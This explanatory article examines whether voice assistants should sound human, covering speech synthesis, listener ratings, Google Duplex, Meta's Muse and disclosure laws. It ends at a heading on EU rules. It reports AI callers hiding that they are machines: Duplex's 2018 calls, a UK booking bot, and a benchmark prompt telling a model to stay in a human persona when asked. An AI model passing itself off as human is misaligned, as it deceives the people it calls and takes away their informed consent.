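# Should voice assistants sound human? Listener preference, gendered voices and machines that pass as people on the phone

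## What makes a machine voice sound human

A voice assistant, such as Siri, Alexa or the voice feature of ChatGPT, is software that people operate by voice and that answers aloud. Its voice is synthetic, meaning that a machine generates the speech instead of playing back a sentence someone recorded. For decades hardly anyone could mistake a synthetic voice for a person's, but the best ones now often pass as human. They have also spread from home speakers to the telephone, where calling agents (AI systems that place calls and hold the conversation on someone's behalf) reach people who never chose to talk to a machine.

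In late 2026 the leading systems listen and speak at the same time. GPT-Live, the model behind ChatGPT's voice feature, murmurs "mhmm" while the user is still talking, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Since September, other companies have been able to give it custom voices and connect it to phone lines, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. In the recordings that accompany *Dessa*, an October research preview from the payments company Block, the model laughs mid-sentence and interrupts as people do, though the developers picked the clips.

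Designers of a voice assistant make three separate choices: how human the voice sounds, what gender it suggests, and whether to disclose that it is a machine. These choices can be combined in any way. For example, a lifelike male voice can open a call by saying that it is an AI. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* describes a contest in which paid testers talk to voice models. The sample instructions for a dental-booking call tell the model to play a receptionist named Alex and to stay in that role even if the caller asks whether it is an AI. Deleting the instruction to stay in role would change the disclosure but not the sound of the voice.

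People in this debate hold roughly four positions. Some want assistants to sound as human as possible, because that makes talking to them easier and more pleasant. Others accept a human-sounding voice if the assistant says it is a machine. A third group wants voices to sound artificial, so that the sound itself warns listeners that they are hearing a machine. Croucher argued in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone* (2026) that robotic voices did this for decades. Critics of gendered design say that assistants should not have a female-sounding voice by default, or should have no gender at all. A person can hold this last view along with any of the others, because it answers a different question.

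### From rules to recordings to neural networks

Many early computer voices used formant synthesis, which requires no recordings. A program generates a buzz or a hiss, in place of the vocal cords and the breath, and passes it through filters that imitate the resonances of the throat and mouth. These resonances, called formants, let a listener tell "ee" from "ah". Linguists write the rules that move the filters from one sound to the next. *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (Tan, Qin and colleagues, 2021) explains that the resulting speech is easy to understand and takes little computing power, but sounds less natural and has audible artefacts. It did not sound like the monotone robots in films. *Robotic Speech* (2007), a post on the blog of the speech company Sensory, compared DECtalk, a well-known synthesiser of the 1980s, to a speaker with "an intoxicated Swedish accent".

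Engineers then turned to real speech, recording a voice actor at great length, cutting the recordings into pieces and joining the pieces into new sentences. In unit selection, the refined form of this method, an algorithm searches the database for pieces that fit together with few breaks in the sound and a consistent melody (*The Theory behind Controllable Expressive Speech Synthesis*, 2019). The timbre is authentic because every piece is human speech, but *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes audible joins and mechanical intonation. A familiar example is a station announcement in which the name of the town is at slightly the wrong pitch. Statistical models came into use in the 1990s. They were more flexible and needed fewer recordings, but they sounded muffled or buzzing.

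Neural text-to-speech (TTS), which uses a neural network to turn written text into spoken audio, removed most of these faults. A typical system first rewrites the text in speakable form, so that "Jan. 24" becomes "January twenty-fourth". It then predicts a spectrogram, a map of how much energy the voice carries at each frequency over time. Finally, a component called the vocoder converts the spectrogram into a sound wave. Google's WaveNet showed in 2016 that a network could generate the wave itself, with convincing inflection. In many newer systems, according to *Constructing Dynamic Conversations with Neural Back-channel Generation and Voice-line Scheduling* (2026), a language model predicts short codes for snippets of sound, much as a chatbot predicts words, and a decoder turns the codes into speech. Sun and colleagues judge that the results are often difficult to tell from real recordings.

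A system that reads text aloud well can still be poor at conversation. The first version of ChatGPT's voice feature chained together a model that transcribed the user's speech, a language model that wrote a reply, and a TTS model that read it out. *TASTE2* (2026) points out that only text passes between the parts of such a chain, so emotion, intonation and speaking rate never reach the model that writes the reply. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* gives the example of a bank's voice agent asking a customer whether they recognise a suspicious payment. A firm "yes" and a hesitant "yes" may mean different things, but their transcripts are identical.

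Speech-to-speech models take in and produce audio directly, without a separate text-to-speech step, so a speaker's hesitation at least reaches the model. Early ones waited for silence before answering. The newest are full-duplex, meaning they listen and speak at the same time, and can decide many times a second whether to talk, wait or murmur agreement.

### Five ways to give a machine away

In a half-minute call to book a table, there are five points at which a listener could tell that the caller is a machine. Suppose a calling agent rings a restaurant and asks for a table for four on Thursday at seven. The woman who answers doesn't catch the day and asks, "Tuesday?" The agent corrects her. She says "let me just check", goes quiet while she looks through the book, and reads out the times she has left. The agent takes half past six and says goodbye.

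The most obvious factor is the quality of individual sounds. A buzz under the vowels or a click where two recordings meet will expose the caller as a machine within a few words. Good neural voices rarely make such mistakes on common words, but they are more likely to falter on an unusual surname for the booking. Sun and colleagues report that systems may handle frequent words consistently but switch to an irregular accent on rare ones.

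Prosody, the pitch, loudness and timing of speech, affects whether a voice sounds human. Suppose a voice says "Thursday" and the listener asks, "Tuesday?" A person would repeat the word with stress on the first syllable, "*Thurs*day", because that is the part the listener got wrong. A voice that repeats the word exactly as it said it before sounds like a machine, even if every sound in it is perfect.

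Human talk is full of disfluencies, hesitations such as "um". Designers can add them to synthetic speech, but they have to place them carefully. In 2018 the speech researcher Timo Baumann explained in Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex's Chatter Is Not Quite Human* that "so" tells a listener that information is coming and "umm" gives them a moment to prepare for it. The "um" in "For, um, Thursday at seven" therefore helps the listener, while a random "um" between "half" and "past" doesn't help and sounds odd. Baumann thought that Duplex, Google's 2018 phone-booking system, probably put its hesitations in reasonable places but didn't use them strategically.

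Delay is harder to disguise. People take turns speaking within a fraction of a second, as Uberti and Malkani note in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026). If the agent is slow to correct the day, the woman will assume it did not hear her and ask again, and its answer will overlap with her second question. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gives the wait before a model's first sound as 0.61 seconds for Phonic 1, 0.81 for Grok Voice 3.0 and between 1.2 and 1.4 for GPT-Live-1, which is long enough for a busy receptionist to notice.

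Turn-taking is what current systems handle worst. When the woman goes quiet over her book, a system that relies on silence to detect the end of a turn may start talking. While she reads out the free times, a human caller would say "uh-huh" now and then to show that they are still on the line and that she should go on. Linguists call these signals backchannels. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 full-duplex models on 4,691 short situations, more than half of them cut from recordings of real conversations. The four commercial models stopped talking every time a user interrupted them, but they took their turn within the expected time in only 27.5% to 41.3% of cases and produced a fitting backchannel in only 0.2% to 3.8%. Across all 14 models, the success rate was far higher when the situation called for a delayed reply (60.9%) than for an immediate one (8.0%).

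Those numbers seem inconsistent with the leaderboard, where GPT-Realtime-2.1, one of the same four models, scores above 92% for conversational dynamics. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in scoring. The leaderboard draws on Full-Duplex-Bench, and *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes that benchmark's main measure as the share of cases in which a model takes the turn at all. Dong and colleagues gave credit only when the model came in at the right moment, and timing is what the other person notices on a phone call. They did not test GPT-Live or Dessa, whose makers built them with this weakness in mind.

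### Rating a voice

The usual tests of synthetic speech measure little of this, because listeners hear isolated sentences. They grade each one from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the average is the mean opinion score. A voice that five listeners grade 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3 scores 4.0, and so does one graded 5, 5, 5, 3 and 2, although one listener thought the second voice was poor.

The score depends heavily on what listeners think they are rating. For *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), a Korean model, they rated naturalness and intelligibility together, and a 5 meant "nearly indistinguishable from a real human voice". The protocol in *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) has them rate how much the speech sounds like a native speaker's and ignore mispronunciations. Many researchers ask only about "naturalness", a word that *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) criticises as underspecified.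 In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026) found that listeners let accent influence their naturalness ratings, even though an accent doesn't make a speaker any less human. They suggest defining naturalness as human-likeness, or how much a voice sounds like a person's to listeners, rather than how clear or pleasant it is.

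Scores from different tests also can't be compared directly. In *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026), 15 native speakers of Japanese graded 656 samples, which included unaltered human recordings and others degraded by noise or distortion. The unaltered recordings averaged 3.49, so a synthetic voice that scored 4.2 in another test does not necessarily sound more human than they do. Testers often include real speech as a benchmark for this reason, as *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) reports, and a score without such a benchmark is of little use.

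In a paired comparison, listeners hear two voices and pick one instead of rating them on a scale. The contest with the dental receptionist applies this method to whole calls. Each participant attempts the same task with two unnamed models and chooses the conversation they preferred. The organisers convert the votes into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the gap in points between two players corresponds to a chance of winning. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live led with 1,046 points and OpenAI's GPT Realtime had 944. By the usual formula, participants would choose the Google model in about 64 of 100 pairings between the two. But it completed only 74.6% of its tasks, while the best model on that measure completed 94.7%. Preferred models also tended to answer faster, so preferring a conversation doesn't necessarily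 mean that its voice sounded more human.

To find out what people like about a voice, researchers have to ask about each quality separately. In *The Influence of Synthetic Voice on the Evaluation of a Virtual Character* (2017), Cabral, Cowan and colleagues showed 31 people an animated man with either a human or an artificial voice. Viewers rated from 1 to 7 how likeable, expressive and easy to understand the voice was, and how human-like the character seemed. They liked the human voice better but found the character about equally human-like with either voice. Researchers can ask people to rate eeriness in the same way, and they need that rating or a similar measure to test the uncanny valley hypothesis.

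### The uncanny valley

The uncanny valley is the hypothesis that people find something almost human eerier than something plainly artificial. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed it in 1970 about the look and movement of robots. Applied to voices, it predicts that listeners will like a voice more as it becomes more human, then less when it is almost human, and more again when it sounds fully human. The invented ratings below, on scales from 1 to 7, show the pattern researchers would have to find to support the hypothesis.

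| Voice | Human-likeness | Likeability if there is a valley | Likeability if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formant synthesis | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Joined recordings | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Ordinary neural voice | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Almost human neural voice | 6.2 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Human recording | 6.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Ratings of eeriness should show the opposite pattern and peak in the fourth row. For there to be a valley, likeability has to drop rather than level off, and it has to drop for several voices of similar human-likeness, since listeners may dislike a single voice for its accent or its cheerfulness. The test also has to include voices that sound almost human, because that is where the drop is expected.

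In *The Perception and Analysis of the Likeability and Human Likeness*, Baird, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2018) had 25 listeners rate the likeability and human-likeness of 13 German male voices, from formant synthesis to neural networks, with a human for comparison. Likeability rose steadily with human-likeness. That counts against an uncanny valley, a dip in likeability for voices that are almost human, over the range they covered. However, synthetic voices in 2018 may not yet have been human enough to reach it.

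## The case for sounding human, and Google's phone calls

People who want assistants to sound as human as possible can point to ratings like those from the German study, where listeners liked voices more the more human they sounded. But their main argument is that everyone already knows how to talk to another person, and a machine that talks the same way lets people use that skill instead of learning a new one.

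Google engineers Leviathan and Matias (2018) made the case for sounding human in *Google Duplex*, which presented the company's phone-booking system. They complained that automated phone lines force callers to adjust to the system. People speak more slowly and clearly to machines than to each other, and in simpler sentences. Someone who has bought an assistant may accept that effort, but a receptionist who answers its call didn't buy it and has had no instructions. If the assistant talks like an ordinary customer, she can treat it like one, and her employer doesn't have to train her or install anything.

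A human manner also helps two speakers take turns. When one says "hmm", the other knows that an answer is coming and doesn't repeat her question or decide that the line is dead. A beep could also work, but she would first have to learn what it meant. Leviathan and Matias report that conversations with such disfluencies sounded more familiar and natural in Google's user studies, though they give no figures. This is an argument for human timing and hesitation, but a slightly metallic voice could still say "mm-hmm" at the right moment.

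Another argument for a human-sounding voice is warmth. A flat voice that reads out a cancelled flight or a worrying test result can seem indifferent, and people may not want to talk to it for long. Bloomberg News' *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018) reports that Ryan Germick, a designer who worked on Google's assistant, wanted it to be human enough to keep users engaged. The article adds that engaged users ask more questions and share more information, which Google can use to improve its answers.

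Defenders can also appeal to freedom of choice. People who set up an assistant know that it is a machine, so a lifelike voice doesn't deceive them. Requiring every assistant to sound robotic would impose one group's taste on everyone. By the same argument, users who prefer a robotic voice should be free to choose one. The argument is weaker for phone calls, because the user picks the voice but someone else has to listen to it.

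The phone call matters most, though, to users who can't easily make it themselves. Leviathan and Matias mention that people with impaired hearing and people who don't speak the local language could use Duplex to deal with businesses that take bookings only by phone. Duplex doesn't help them if the person who answers hangs up.

Scott Huffman, an executive on Google's Assistant team, rejected the idea of an obviously robotic caller. "People will probably hang up," he told Bloomberg News. He didn't explain why, but many people associate a mechanical voice with recorded sales calls, and they may hang up before they learn that the call is to book a table. Huffman offered no data for his forecast. He was also talking only about the voice, and in the same interview he suggested that the machine could identify itself by saying, "I'm the Google assistant and I'm calling for a client."

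### Two calls in May 2018

Google presented Duplex on 8 May 2018 at I/O, its annual developer conference. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played audio that Quartz's *Google's almost-human Duplex is designed to keep us in the virtual world* describes as a recorded call to a hair salon. A female-sounding voice asked to book a haircut for a client on 3 May. When the receptionist asked for a second to check, the voice answered "mm-hmm", and the audience laughed. The salon had nothing at noon, so the caller asked for a time between ten and twelve. The receptionist asked which service the client wanted, and The Week's *Google Duplex* gives the machine's reply as "Just a woman's haircut". The machine got a ten o'clock appointment under the name Lisa.

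In the second recording, a male-sounding voice rang a restaurant and asked for a table on Wednesday the 7th. The woman who answered thought it wanted a table for seven. The caller said there would be four people, and she replied that the restaurant took bookings only for five or more, so the four could just turn up. The caller then asked how long the wait usually was and learned that Wednesday would not be busy. This was the more impressive call, because the system didn't get a booking but still worked out that its user could eat there.

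Neither caller said it was a machine. The salon caller said it was calling for a client, but a human assistant would have said the same. Both calls therefore appear to be masquerades, in which a person takes a machine for a human because of its design or because it doesn't disclose what it is. The recording shows only that the hairdresser never questioned the caller, though Engadget, as quoted in The Week, thought the system had convinced the "unsuspecting" hairdresser.

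### How the system worked

Google planned to test Duplex on calls to book tables, book haircuts and ask about holiday opening hours. Leviathan and Matias call limiting Duplex to such narrow tasks one of their key insights. A call about a haircut covers few topics, so engineers can explore nearly everything that might come up and train the system on it. Duplex could not hold a conversation outside those topics.

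At each turn in a call, speech recognition software transcribed what the person had said. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence while keeping a memory of what came earlier, then took in the transcript along with features of the sound, the conversation so far, and facts such as the time of day and the service the user wanted. The system used all this to produce a written reply, which text-to-speech software read aloud. Google had trained the network on a collection of anonymised phone conversations. It trained a separate model of understanding for each errand, using the same collection for all of them.

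The memory was necessary because short answers on the phone are often ambiguous. "OK for 4" can confirm a table at four o'clock or a table for four people, and the sentence that shows which is meant may have come much earlier. Background noise makes the software more likely to have misheard that sentence. People also change their minds partway through a sentence. In one of Google's examples, a speaker starts to give the opening hours for Friday, Saturday and Sunday together, stops, and gives separate hours for Sunday. A system that kept the first version could send its user to a closed restaurant.

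Google created the voice by combining two methods of the time, joining recorded pieces of speech and generating new speech with the neural networks Tacotron and WaveNet. The engineers added "hmm" and "uh" to cover joins between very different pieces of sound and to fill time while the system was processing. This fits Timo Baumann's impression that Duplex didn't use its hesitations strategically. People disagreed about the hesitations because a "hmm" truthfully signalled that the system was still processing, but suggested a person gathering their thoughts to someone who didn't know about the system.

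Google controlled delay just as carefully. Someone who says "hello?" expects an answer at once, so Duplex switched to faster and less reliable models when it detected the need for a quick reply. In extreme cases it didn't wait for the main network at all and could respond in under a tenth of a second, usually with the kind of hesitant reply a person gives after only half understanding. The engineers sometimes added a delay after a very complicated sentence because it made the conversation feel more natural, though a busy receptionist might have preferred a faster reply.

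Duplex also relied on people. It monitored its own calls, and when it detected a task it could not complete, such as scheduling an unusually complex appointment, it alerted a human operator who could finish the job. When Google trained it for a new kind of errand, experienced operators followed the calls and corrected its behaviour as it went along, until it performed well enough to call unsupervised. Leviathan and Matias wrote that Duplex completed "the majority" of its tasks without human involvement, but they did not give a figure.

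### The backlash

The developers in the hall cheered, but Zeynep Tufekci, a professor and frequent critic of technology companies, called the demonstration "horrifying" on Twitter and described Silicon Valley as "ethically lost". According to Bloomberg News, critics objected that Google was putting robots into conversations with people who didn't realise they were talking to one. Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, wrote that a synthetic voice should sound synthetic because successful spoofing destroys trust. Huffman's proposed introduction would meet the complaint about concealment, but not Brand's objection to the human-sounding voice itself.

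Other critics worried less about deception than about the workers who would have to take the calls. Derrick Harris, who wrote a newsletter about AI, told The Spoon, a site about food technology, that he disliked forcing low-wage workers to talk to bots "because rich people are too lazy/important to call". He wondered whether customers would come to see people in service jobs as mere parts of a digital transaction. Announcing that the caller is a machine wouldn't address these concerns, and neither would a robotic voice, which may take more effort to talk to. According to The Week, Wired also raised the possibility that someone might program such an assistant to bombard a business with spam calls.

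The Spoon's *Google's Duplex AI assistant makes restaurant reservation* reports that two people in the restaurant industry, one of them a manager, didn't mind whether an AI made the booking so long as the call took no longer than one from a human. Only two people were asked, and the question was hypothetical, but their answers support the practical half of Google's case, since a competent machine could make the call without wasting their time.

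Google's staff had not settled how human the caller should seem. "We don't want to pretend to be a human," Germick told developers the day after the demonstration. Bloomberg News presents this as a disagreement with Huffman, who wanted a natural voice, but a caller could have one and still introduce itself as software. Google had already decided against giving its assistant a human life story. If asked where it was born, the assistant would dodge the question or joke that it was "born in a meeting", but this helps only people who think to ask.

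Another employee thought the fears were exaggerated because Duplex could do so little, and compared it to OpenTable, a website that takes restaurant bookings automatically without anyone fearing that it will learn to dupe people. Duplex couldn't answer like a human if asked about anything except hair or restaurants, and it might end the call, which would give it away. These limits reduced what the system could do with a listener's misplaced trust, but they didn't make it easier to notice that the caller was a machine, since a busy receptionist has little reason to ask about anything but the booking.

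On the day of the demonstration, Leviathan and Matias wrote that transparency was a key part of a good experience and that Google would be "experimenting with the right approach" over the coming months. They spoke of making the intent of the call clear, which is less than disclosing that the caller is a machine. Google also told reporters that it would be open about where and when it used Duplex, but The Week noted that it did not specify how. Within days Google went further, promising that it was designing the feature with "disclosure built-in" and would make sure the system identified itself.

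### Were the calls real?

Some people doubted that the calls had happened as Google presented them. Duplex sounded so human that many thought it was fake, according to KQED's *Google's new phone assistant sounds eerily human*. The audience had heard recordings, and NZ Herald pointed out that Google had yet to show the system working live. The news site Axios noticed that the people who answered in the recordings never named their business. Its reporters called more than two dozen salons and restaurants, and every one answered with its name. Google might have cut the names to protect the businesses, but then it would have edited the recordings.

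Leviathan and Matias had written that the examples were conversations between a fully automatic system and real businesses. They also published a photograph of Leviathan and a colleague eating a meal they said Duplex had booked. All of this evidence came from Google, so it could not satisfy a sceptic.

Google provided better evidence that summer by letting reporters answer Duplex's calls. KQED's reporter played the maître d' at Oren's Hummus Shop, a restaurant, and each participant spoke with the system for about a minute and a half. By then, Duplex identified itself as Google's and said it was recording the call. The trial showed that it could handle unscripted conversations with strangers, at least briefly and within the tasks it was built for. The trial could not show whether an ordinary restaurant worker would mistake the voice for a person's, because everyone in the room knew the caller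 was a machine.

Duplex continued to handle easy bookings well after Google released it to the public. The Spoon described a video from the technology site VentureBeat in which the assistant reserved a table, but noted that the call covered little beyond the time and the number of guests. A host might also ask about allergies or whether the party was celebrating something.

In May 2019 The New York Times reported that people were making some of the Duplex calls. Google told the newspaper that about 25% of calls began with a human caller and that a person stepped in during about 15% of the calls that the machine began. People therefore took part in about 36 of every 100 calls. In the reporters' own test, people made three of the four successful bookings.

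That makes the later successes weaker evidence, since a restaurant owner who found a Duplex call wonderfully natural in 2019 may have been talking to a person. It doesn't mean the 2018 recordings were fake. Google had no need to invent calls when it could select two good ones for the stage, and it had described human operators in its first account of the system.

### Google's calls since 2025

Google's newer calling services handle simpler requests, but for more kinds of businesses. In July 2025, after tests that began in January, the company let everyone in the United States use AI to call local businesses about prices and availability, according to a Verge report in Slashdot's *Google's AI Can Now Make Phone Calls*. The feature covered businesses such as pet groomers, dry cleaners and car repair shops. A user who searched for a groomer saw a button under the listing for having AI check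 the price. Google's system told businesses that the calls were automated, as the company had promised in 2018.

In November 2025 Google extended the idea to shopping. According to instructions it updated in July 2026, users search for a toy or an electronic device "near me", choose the option to have Google confirm that a shop has it in stock, and answer a few questions about the product. Google then calls the relevant shops and sends a summary by text or email. In 2018, Leviathan and Matias had argued that Duplex would spare businesses some calls, because it could ask once about holiday hours and publish the answer for everybody. With the shopping service, one customer's request can prompt calls to several shops, most of which won't make the sale. Harris's complaint about the people who answer therefore applies more strongly than it did to Duplex, even though the caller discloses that it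 is automated.

Google's assistant Gemini now makes more general calls. Google launched Call for Me on 24 September 2026, at first only as a preview for paying subscribers in the United States with a Pixel 11 phone. *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* (Oberoi, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants to add a second pizza to an order. Gemini calls the restaurant, gets through any phone menu and waits on hold. When a person comes on the line, it says that it is an AI assistant calling on the user's behalf. The user can follow a live transcript and take over the call at any point.

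That opening is close to the one Huffman suggested in 2018, although "AI assistant" is clearer than "the Google assistant", which a busy waiter might have taken to mean a human employee. Letting the customer take over if the conversation goes wrong is also more transparent than Duplex's handover to an operator, because the restaurant has already heard about the customer.

Keverenge (2026) reports in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* that Call for Me reached Pixel 10 phones in November. Rosenberg (2026) writes in *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* that Google announced on 17 November that Gemini's calling would roll out free in the United States, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India. Rosenberg, a consultant who sells AI receptionists to small businesses, says he almost hung up on a caller whose voice was "a little too polite".

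### Muse and the people behind it

Meta entered the same business in September 2026 with Muse, a personal agent that sends emails, shops and books travel. Within days, Meta began testing a feature that lets the agent call American businesses, and it expanded the test on 16 September. In November it opened the feature to all paying subscribers in the United States, whose plans start at $20 a month, Keverenge reports. The agent can schedule appointments, make reservations and wait on hold, according to *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026).

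How Muse introduces itself is less clear than how Gemini does. The fullest account of Muse's early calls is Reuters journalist Katie Paul's *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse* (2026). The report quotes no greeting, but one of the complaints in it shows that at least one business found out it was talking to an AI.

Some businesses that received calls from Muse, however, may have been talking to a person. In *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, Koebler (2026) reported for 404 Media that Meta was testing a "human agent layer". According to an internal post to employees, Muse could hand a request to a trained person, who would make the call and see it through. Contractors in call centres did this work. Paul found that Meta switched the option on for half of its employees, who could opt out by joining a group.

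One employee wrote that a tester had not known a human was making the call and "was only told after". The tester had shared information assuming that only a secure AI would handle it. Koebler gives the example of a sensitive doctor's appointment, which a user might happily trust to software but not to a stranger in a call centre. Meta assured its staff that the contractors had a lot of training in keeping data safe, but an employee replied that training is not a security mechanism.

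The complaint about Duplex in 2018 was that the receptionist didn't know she was speaking to a machine. In the Muse test the business heard a real person, but the customer thought a machine was handling the request. A rule that machines must announce themselves to the people they call would not have helped the tester, who needed to know that a human would see their information before they handed it over. Google's users in 2019 were in a similar position whenever an operator made their booking, but a restaurant booking reveals much less than a call to a doctor or an insurer.

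Meta said it ran the test because people were better at the job. A vice-president wrote that in some tests human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, compared with a "lower percentage of AI calling" that she did not specify. An employee who had asked Muse to negotiate his internet bill learned from the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference. The vice-president apologised to him, admitted that it was "a miss" to start without proper disclosures, and wrote that Meta had withdrawn the feature for the time being. A spokesperson described employees' response as "overwhelmingly positive" and promised that the company would release the feature only with such disclosures.

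About a decade earlier, Meta had tested an assistant in its Messenger app, called M, that also relied on people. Paul notes that, according to later media reports, humans carried out around 70% of M's tasks. Companies are always tempted to do this, because a human caller fixes the machine's mistakes and the customer can't tell the difference.

### Do people hang up?

Meta brought in the human callers partly because businesses were hanging up on its AI caller. An employee who tried to have Muse call his insurance company complained that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI". Paul describes a broader "reluctance to engage" among people who receive robocalls. Huffman's prediction that people would hang up on machines seems to have come true, at least at this insurer.

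But Huffman had predicted that people would hang up on a robotic voice, and he offered a human-sounding one as the remedy. If staff at the insurer hung up because Muse told them it was a machine, a more lifelike voice would not have kept them on the line. Muse would have had to leave that out, and Huffman himself had proposed an announcement.

As an invented example, suppose that out of 100 calls, people hang up on 40 when the voice is robotic, on 30 when a human-sounding voice announces that it is an AI, and on 5 when the same voice doesn't disclose this. The human-sounding voice would then prevent 10 hang-ups with disclosure and another 25 without it, so most of the benefit that Huffman hoped for would depend on deceiving people. If people hung up on only 8 of the calls with disclosure, almost all of the benefit would remain without deception, and his argument would be sound.

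We can't tell from the insurer's behaviour which of these is closer to the truth. "When they hear it is AI" could mean that Muse announced itself or that something in its voice or timing gave it away. An insurer's staff also have to check who they are speaking to before they discuss a policy, so they might turn away a human stranger who rang on a customer's behalf. A restaurant that wants to fill its tables has less to lose by listening. Some of Muse's calls to companies did work. Koebler quotes a Meta researcher for whom it got through a phone menu, waited on hold and resolved a problem with customer service.

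Meta's success rates don't settle the question either. Human callers may have done better because nobody hung up on them, or because they were better at conversation once it began. Voice models still handle conversational timing poorly, so the second explanation could account for much of the gap. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary the voice and the announcement independently, as some experiments on disclosure do.

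A human-sounding bot that doesn't disclose that it is a machine can also lose the listener's goodwill later in the call. Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers the phone himself every day. Faisal (2026), in *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*, reports that Strauss recently took a call from what sounded like a very realistic human, felt something was slightly off, and asked whether it was a bot. "Yes this is an AI booking process," it replied. Strauss argued with it and told it never to call again. Faisal doesn't say who made the bot, and the calling feature that Meta opened in November was for American businesses.

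Strauss's reaction is much less relaxed than the attitude restaurant workers described to The Spoon in 2018. They were imagining an occasional call from a competent machine, whereas restaurants now also deal with bots that compete for tables online. The booking platform Resy has banned bots altogether. Restaurants may distrust an honest automated caller because of other bots' bad reputation, and every hang-up gives a less scrupulous company another reason to leave the announcement out.

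## The case for a human voice that announces itself, and the laws that require it

Dave Strauss, the London restaurant owner, found out that he was talking to a booking bot only because he asked. People who accept human-sounding assistants as long as the assistants say they are machines think the bot should have told him at the start, and that its realistic voice would not have wronged him if it had. They object to the listener's false belief, which can come from a human name or a dodged question as well as from a lifelike voice.

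Suppose a calling agent rings two salons in the same lifelike voice. It tells the first that it is an AI calling for Maria Lopez, but only asks the second for a haircut appointment on Friday. Most people would probably say that only the second receptionist has reason to complain, which suggests that the problem is the missing disclosure rather than the voice.

One reason to tell a receptionist that a machine is calling is consent. If she knows, she can refuse to deal with it, ask to speak to the customer, or be careful about what she says to software that may record every word. A designer who hides the machine takes these decisions away from her, and benefits only if she would have decided differently had she known.

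The person answering the call also needs to know how far to trust the caller. A human who murmurs "mm-hmm" has usually understood, but a machine may not have, so the person answering might repeat the date to a machine. A customer who hears on an insurer's phone line that their policy covers floods might ask for that in writing if they knew a machine had said it.

Disclosure also matters for accountability. If a party of four misses its reservation, the restaurant needs someone to charge for the table, so it has to know whom the AI is calling for. Disclosing that the caller is an AI doesn't provide that information, and the law in some places requires one disclosure but not the other.

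### Turing's red flag

These ideas are older than Duplex. In 2010, delegates at a retreat held by two British research councils drew up principles for people who design, build and use robots. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) reproduces several of them, including that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent" and that a person should be legally responsible for it. The principles were only recommendations, and the paper proposes making them binding, with a registered legal custodian for each autonomous robot.

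In *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, proposed a law that designers should make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and that the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. He took the name from a British act of 1865 that required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle.

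The second part is the position described above, but the first goes further. A calling agent with a perfect human voice and an honest greeting would satisfy the second part but might still break the first. Walsh compares the first part to a 2004 Californian law that bans displaying toy guns in public unless they are clear or brightly coloured. A police officer can see that an orange gun is a toy without being told, and some people want listeners to be able to recognise a machine's voice in the same way.

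Walsh's history of the field gives a reason to want both parts. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that parodied a psychotherapist, and his secretary asked to be left alone to talk to it. She presumably knew it was a program, since she worked for Weizenbaum. If so, an announcement would not have changed how she felt about it.

Walsh modelled the greeting on the warning that a call is being recorded, which callers must give in many American states and in countries such as Australia, Canada and Germany. He imagined a future message telling people that they were about to talk to a bot and could press 1 for a human. He also asked Siri whether it was a computer, and it replied, "I can neither confirm nor deny my current existential status." When he asked whether it was human, it said that it was an assistant and that this was all that mattered. Walsh accepted that hardly anyone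 was fooled, but he thought that having such software on millions of phones set a dangerous precedent.

He allowed that people may sometimes trust a machine more when they know it is one. He argued that a driver in fog can leave a smaller gap behind a car they know is driving itself, because that car's radar can detect that the road is clear. A receptionist might likewise trust a machine more than a person to get a phone number right.

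Walsh conceded that machines that pass as human might make for better interactive fiction and, more controversially, better companions for the elderly. He also admitted that the 1865 act restricted cars more than safety required, which benefited the railways. Parliament withdrew the act in 1896, and he thought society might one day repeal a Turing red flag law too, once AI systems had become normal. But people who know that many callers are machines still don't know whether a particular caller is one.

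When Google demonstrated Duplex in 2018, Walsh tweeted, "Assistants should not pretend to be humans!" CIO Australia quoted him that year alongside a survey by the consultancy Capgemini of 10,000 consumers in ten countries. Two-thirds wanted to know when they were interacting with an AI system. About 17% had no interest in knowing, and about 17% said it didn't matter. Among Australians, 70% wanted to know, the fourth-highest share, after India, Spain and Italy. Yet 45% said they would be comfortable having an AI assistant make a call for them, such as one to book a salon appointment.

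Those answers support people who want machines to make calls and to disclose that they are machines. But Capgemini surveyed consumers, who would mostly be using the machine to make calls, rather than the people who answer salon phones. It is also easy to say in a survey that you want to be informed. Experiments are needed to test whether people behave differently once they know.

### What the EU requires

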